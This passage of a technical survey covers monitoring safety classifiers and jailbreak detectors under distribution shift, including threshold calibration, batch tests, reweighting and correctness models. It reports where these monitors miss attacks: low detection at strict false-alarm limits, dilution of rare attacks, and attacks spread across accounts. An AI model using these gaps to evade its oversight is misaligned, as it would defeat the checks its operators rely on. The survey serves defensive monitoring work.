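Leong ran the DeBERTa monitor, with its original threshold, on a mix of harmless prompts from five sources, including programming, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on this mix lowered it to 2.6%. Creative writing contributed most, as DeBERTa wrongly flagged 62% of the creative prompts. Even without the creative prompts, the scores were distributed differently from the reference.

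### Classifier thresholds on real user prompts

The safety classifier's own threshold has the same problem. In the jailbreak detector experiments described earlier, Tehabsim and colleagues also applied MTK's Dolly threshold to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of them, but MTK flagged 23.6% for Llama-2, 11.6% for Llama-3, 27.2% for Mistral and 25.2% for Vicuna.

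The sample of 200 Dolly prompts was small, but chance alone would rarely have raised the false-positive rate above about 9%. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on samples of 200 ToxicChat prompts, the false-positive rate was lower, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, which both contain real user prompts, than from Dolly to either.

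Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But its average detection rate across twelve families of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. A linear probe showed the same pattern on all four models:

| Model | User prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
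|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Recalibration lowered the detection rates, but it didn't make the detectors worse at separating attacks from harmless prompts. The earlier, higher rates had depended on far more false alarms than the 5% the threshold was supposed to allow. When false alarms were limited to 1%, none of the detectors that use a model's internal computations caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

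For some attacks, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. The scores of SAA, a jailbreak that appends an optimized string to the request, lie close together. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues measured these false-positive rates on 500 harmless prompts, so each has a standard error of about one percentage point. A different sample of calibration prompts could therefore have greatly raised or lowered the detection rate. Operators should report the detection rate for each family of attack and repeat the calibration on several samples.

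Live traffic usually has no labels, so a calibration sample may contain attacks. If 1% of the sample is attacks that score higher than all the harmless texts, a threshold that flags 5% of the sample flags only about 4% of the harmless texts. The operator gets fewer false alarms than planned but misses more attacks.

### Testing batches of prompts

An attacker who keeps rewording a prompt may eventually find a version that a classifier accepts, but the many attempts can still change the distribution of the traffic. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a two-sample test for detecting this change. The test compares a language model's hidden states on a batch of incoming prompts with its hidden states on a reference batch without attacks. It adapts to the data instead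 of using fixed rules, and developers don't need examples of attacks to use it.

The test returns an anomaly score and the activation features that best separate the batches. These features can help the operator decide which prompts to read. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features divided the jailbreaks into two groups, direct requests and requests inside an elaborate scaffold. The same division appeared in harmless prompts, so it may reflect the form of a prompt more than its harmfulness.

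Rare attacks are hard to detect in a batch because the harmless prompts dilute them. Let ρ be the share of attacks, *m*ₐ the average representation of an attack, and *m*ᵦ that of a harmless prompt. The average of the whole batch then differs from the harmless average by

[(1 − ρ)*m*ᵦ + ρ*m*ₐ] − *m*ᵦ = ρ(*m*ₐ − *m*ᵦ).

MMD² is the squared length of this difference in the kernel's space, so it is proportional to the square of the attacks' share of the batch, ρ. If attacks make up 5% of a batch, MMD² is on average 1/400 of its value for a batch of attacks alone. Random variation in the harmless prompts hardly shrinks, so a test needs roughly a hundred times as many prompts to detect attacks when their share is ten times smaller.

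Liu, Guo and Dong measured this dilution in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026). In model extraction, an attacker sends many ordinary-looking queries and trains a copy of the model on the answers. Their detector computed MMD on sentence embeddings of 1,500 queries at a time. They set the threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other, so they needed no examples of attacks.

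| Share of attack queries | Attack queries per batch | Batches detected |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 375 | 100% |
| 10% | 150 | 93.7% |
| 5% | 75 | 59.0% |

The detector flagged 0.3% of harmless batches. The dangerous requests a safety classifier looks for may be much rarer than 5%. At 0.1%, a batch of 1,500 would contain one or two.

Operators can reduce the dilution by grouping traffic by account, since attacks may make up a large share of one attacker's messages. Li found a similar benefit from grouping by topic. When quality dropped in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, but separate monitors for each topic did, using the same number of expensive checks. Separate monitors need stricter alarm thresholds to limit total false alarms. Grouping by account fails if an attacker spreads requests over many accounts.

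Another option is a CUSUM monitor, which adds up small deviations from the reference average and raises an alarm when the total becomes large. In Leong's simulation, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor with a window of 100 detected at least 80% of cases only once shifted prompts made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM could do so at 4%, with a delay of about 930 texts. But in two runs on mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms on 6.6% of streams in one and on all of them in the other, so an operator should test it on representative traffic first.

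### Reweighting old labels

After an alarm, an operator may want to estimate the classifier's errors before labelling any new texts. Density-ratio reweighting does this by giving each old labelled text a weight equal to its probability in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old data. As before, let *d*(*x*) be a balanced discriminator's estimated probability that text *x* is new. Then

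*w*(*x*) = *d*(*x*) / (1 − *d*(*x*)).

Suppose texts with computer code rise from 10% to 30% of traffic. Each old text with code gets a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3, and every other old text gets 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. If the classifier is wrong on 12% of texts with code and 2% of the rest, the estimated error rate rises from 3% to 5%. This estimate is correct only if the labelling rule hasn't changed and the old data contain every kind of text in the new traffic.

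Prinster and colleagues used such weights to prevent alarms about harmless changes. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, whom the training data cover well, their method reweights the earlier patients and continues monitoring. It raises an alarm if the shift is too extreme for reweighting or if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. A second test that uses only the inputs helps separate these causes. If that test detects no change, the alarm points to a change in the relation. The method needs the true outcome for each new case, which the operator of a safety classifier rarely has.

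Reweighting collapses when the discriminator separates the old and new texts perfectly. Then *d*(*x*) is close to 0 for every old text, and all the weights are close to 0. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so they all became 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, but the program still runs and gives an answer. A common diagnostic can make this failure look like success. The effective sample size,

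(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²,

was about 300 for 300 old texts, which would normally be a good sign.

The weights collapsed in this way for three of the four classifiers. Leong used the weights to adjust prediction sets, which list the plausible labels for a text and should contain the true one 90% of the time. On public jailbreaks, the sets for Llama Guard contained the true label only 55.5% of the time. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, reduced the embeddings from 4,096 dimensions to 32. The discriminator could then no longer separate the datasets perfectly, and this coverage rose to 88.5%. For ShieldGemma, it rose from 69.0% to 89.5%.

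This only partly fixes the problem. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. Llama Guard's effective sample size at 32 dimensions was 19.6, so a few texts determined the result. Leong measured the improvement in coverage on only one type of shift and didn't report the size of the prediction sets. A set that lists both "safe" and "unsafe" always contains the true label, so coverage could have improved because more sets listed both. The old texts were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, and this kind of reweighting is not designed for that change.

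A discriminator can perfectly separate its training texts even when the two datasets don't differ. Leong split the reference texts for Text-Moderation into two random groups and trained a discriminator on their 768-dimensional embeddings. The discriminator was 94% accurate on its training texts but had a held-out AUC of 0.53, and 30% of the weights fell to the lower limit. An operator should therefore compute the weights on held-out texts, and distrust the method if the held-out AUC is still close to 1.

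### Estimating errors with few labels

An operator with a small labelling budget can combine human labels with automated ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to monitor a model's error directly. In its basic form, an automated labeller estimates the model's error rate on a large sample, and human labels on a small sample correct the labeller's bias. Suppose the automated labels give an error rate of 6% on 10,000 texts. On 300 of those texts that people have also labelled, the automated labels give 7% and the human labels give 9%. The corrected estimate is 6% + (9% − 7%) = 8%.

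Zhang and colleagues compute a lower bound on the error that stays valid under continuous monitoring, and raise an alarm only when this bound exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. A harmless change in the inputs should therefore rarely trigger the alarm, even if a discriminator would easily detect the change.

The automated labeller can change too, for example when a company updates the model behind its API. To detect this, Li has the current labeller regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples. New traffic can't affect these examples, so any change in their scores must come from the labeller. With 200 examples, the method detected a switch to a different model version in all 60 streams on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. The operator of a guard model hosted by another company could use the same check.

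### CorrectGuard

Privacy rules may prevent people from reading any live prompts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests whether a second model, called a correctness model, can estimate a guard's errors in that situation. It receives the text and the guard's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. It learns from labelled public data and needs no access to the guard's internals.

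Researchers at Microsoft used 13 datasets and held out each in turn. The simplest baseline marks every verdict correct, so its accuracy equals the guard's. The table compares this baseline with three correctness models: GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in its prompt, a fine-tuned Phi-4, and a small network that receives only a "fingerprint" of the text. The fingerprint keeps the sign of each number in an embedding and adds noise, for cases where even software is not allowed to read the original.

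| Guard model | Guard's accuracy | GPT-5.4 | Phi-4 | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 82.5% | 73.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 72.1% |

A guard has only two possible verdicts, so predicting that "safe" is wrong is the same as predicting "unsafe". The correctness model is in effect a second safety classifier, which makes the gains less surprising. Its accuracy in the table is the accuracy it would have if it replaced the guard. It can miss the same unfamiliar attacks as the guard, and Faulkner and colleagues found errors that several correctness models shared.

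The method is more useful for deciding which verdicts to check. The researchers ranked the verdicts by their estimated probability of being correct and accepted only those ranked highest. With up to 15% of accepted verdicts allowed to be wrong, they could accept between 37.5% and 52.0% of all verdicts, using the best correctness model for each guard. An operator could send the rest to a stronger model. However, the researchers set these cutoffs using the test labels, and an operator without labels couldn't confirm that the error rate stayed within 15%.

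The probabilities are also too inaccurate to estimate a guard's overall accuracy. Even for the best-calibrated model, the predicted and actual accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average. With errors that large, the estimate couldn't reliably detect a drop in accuracy from 95% to 80%.
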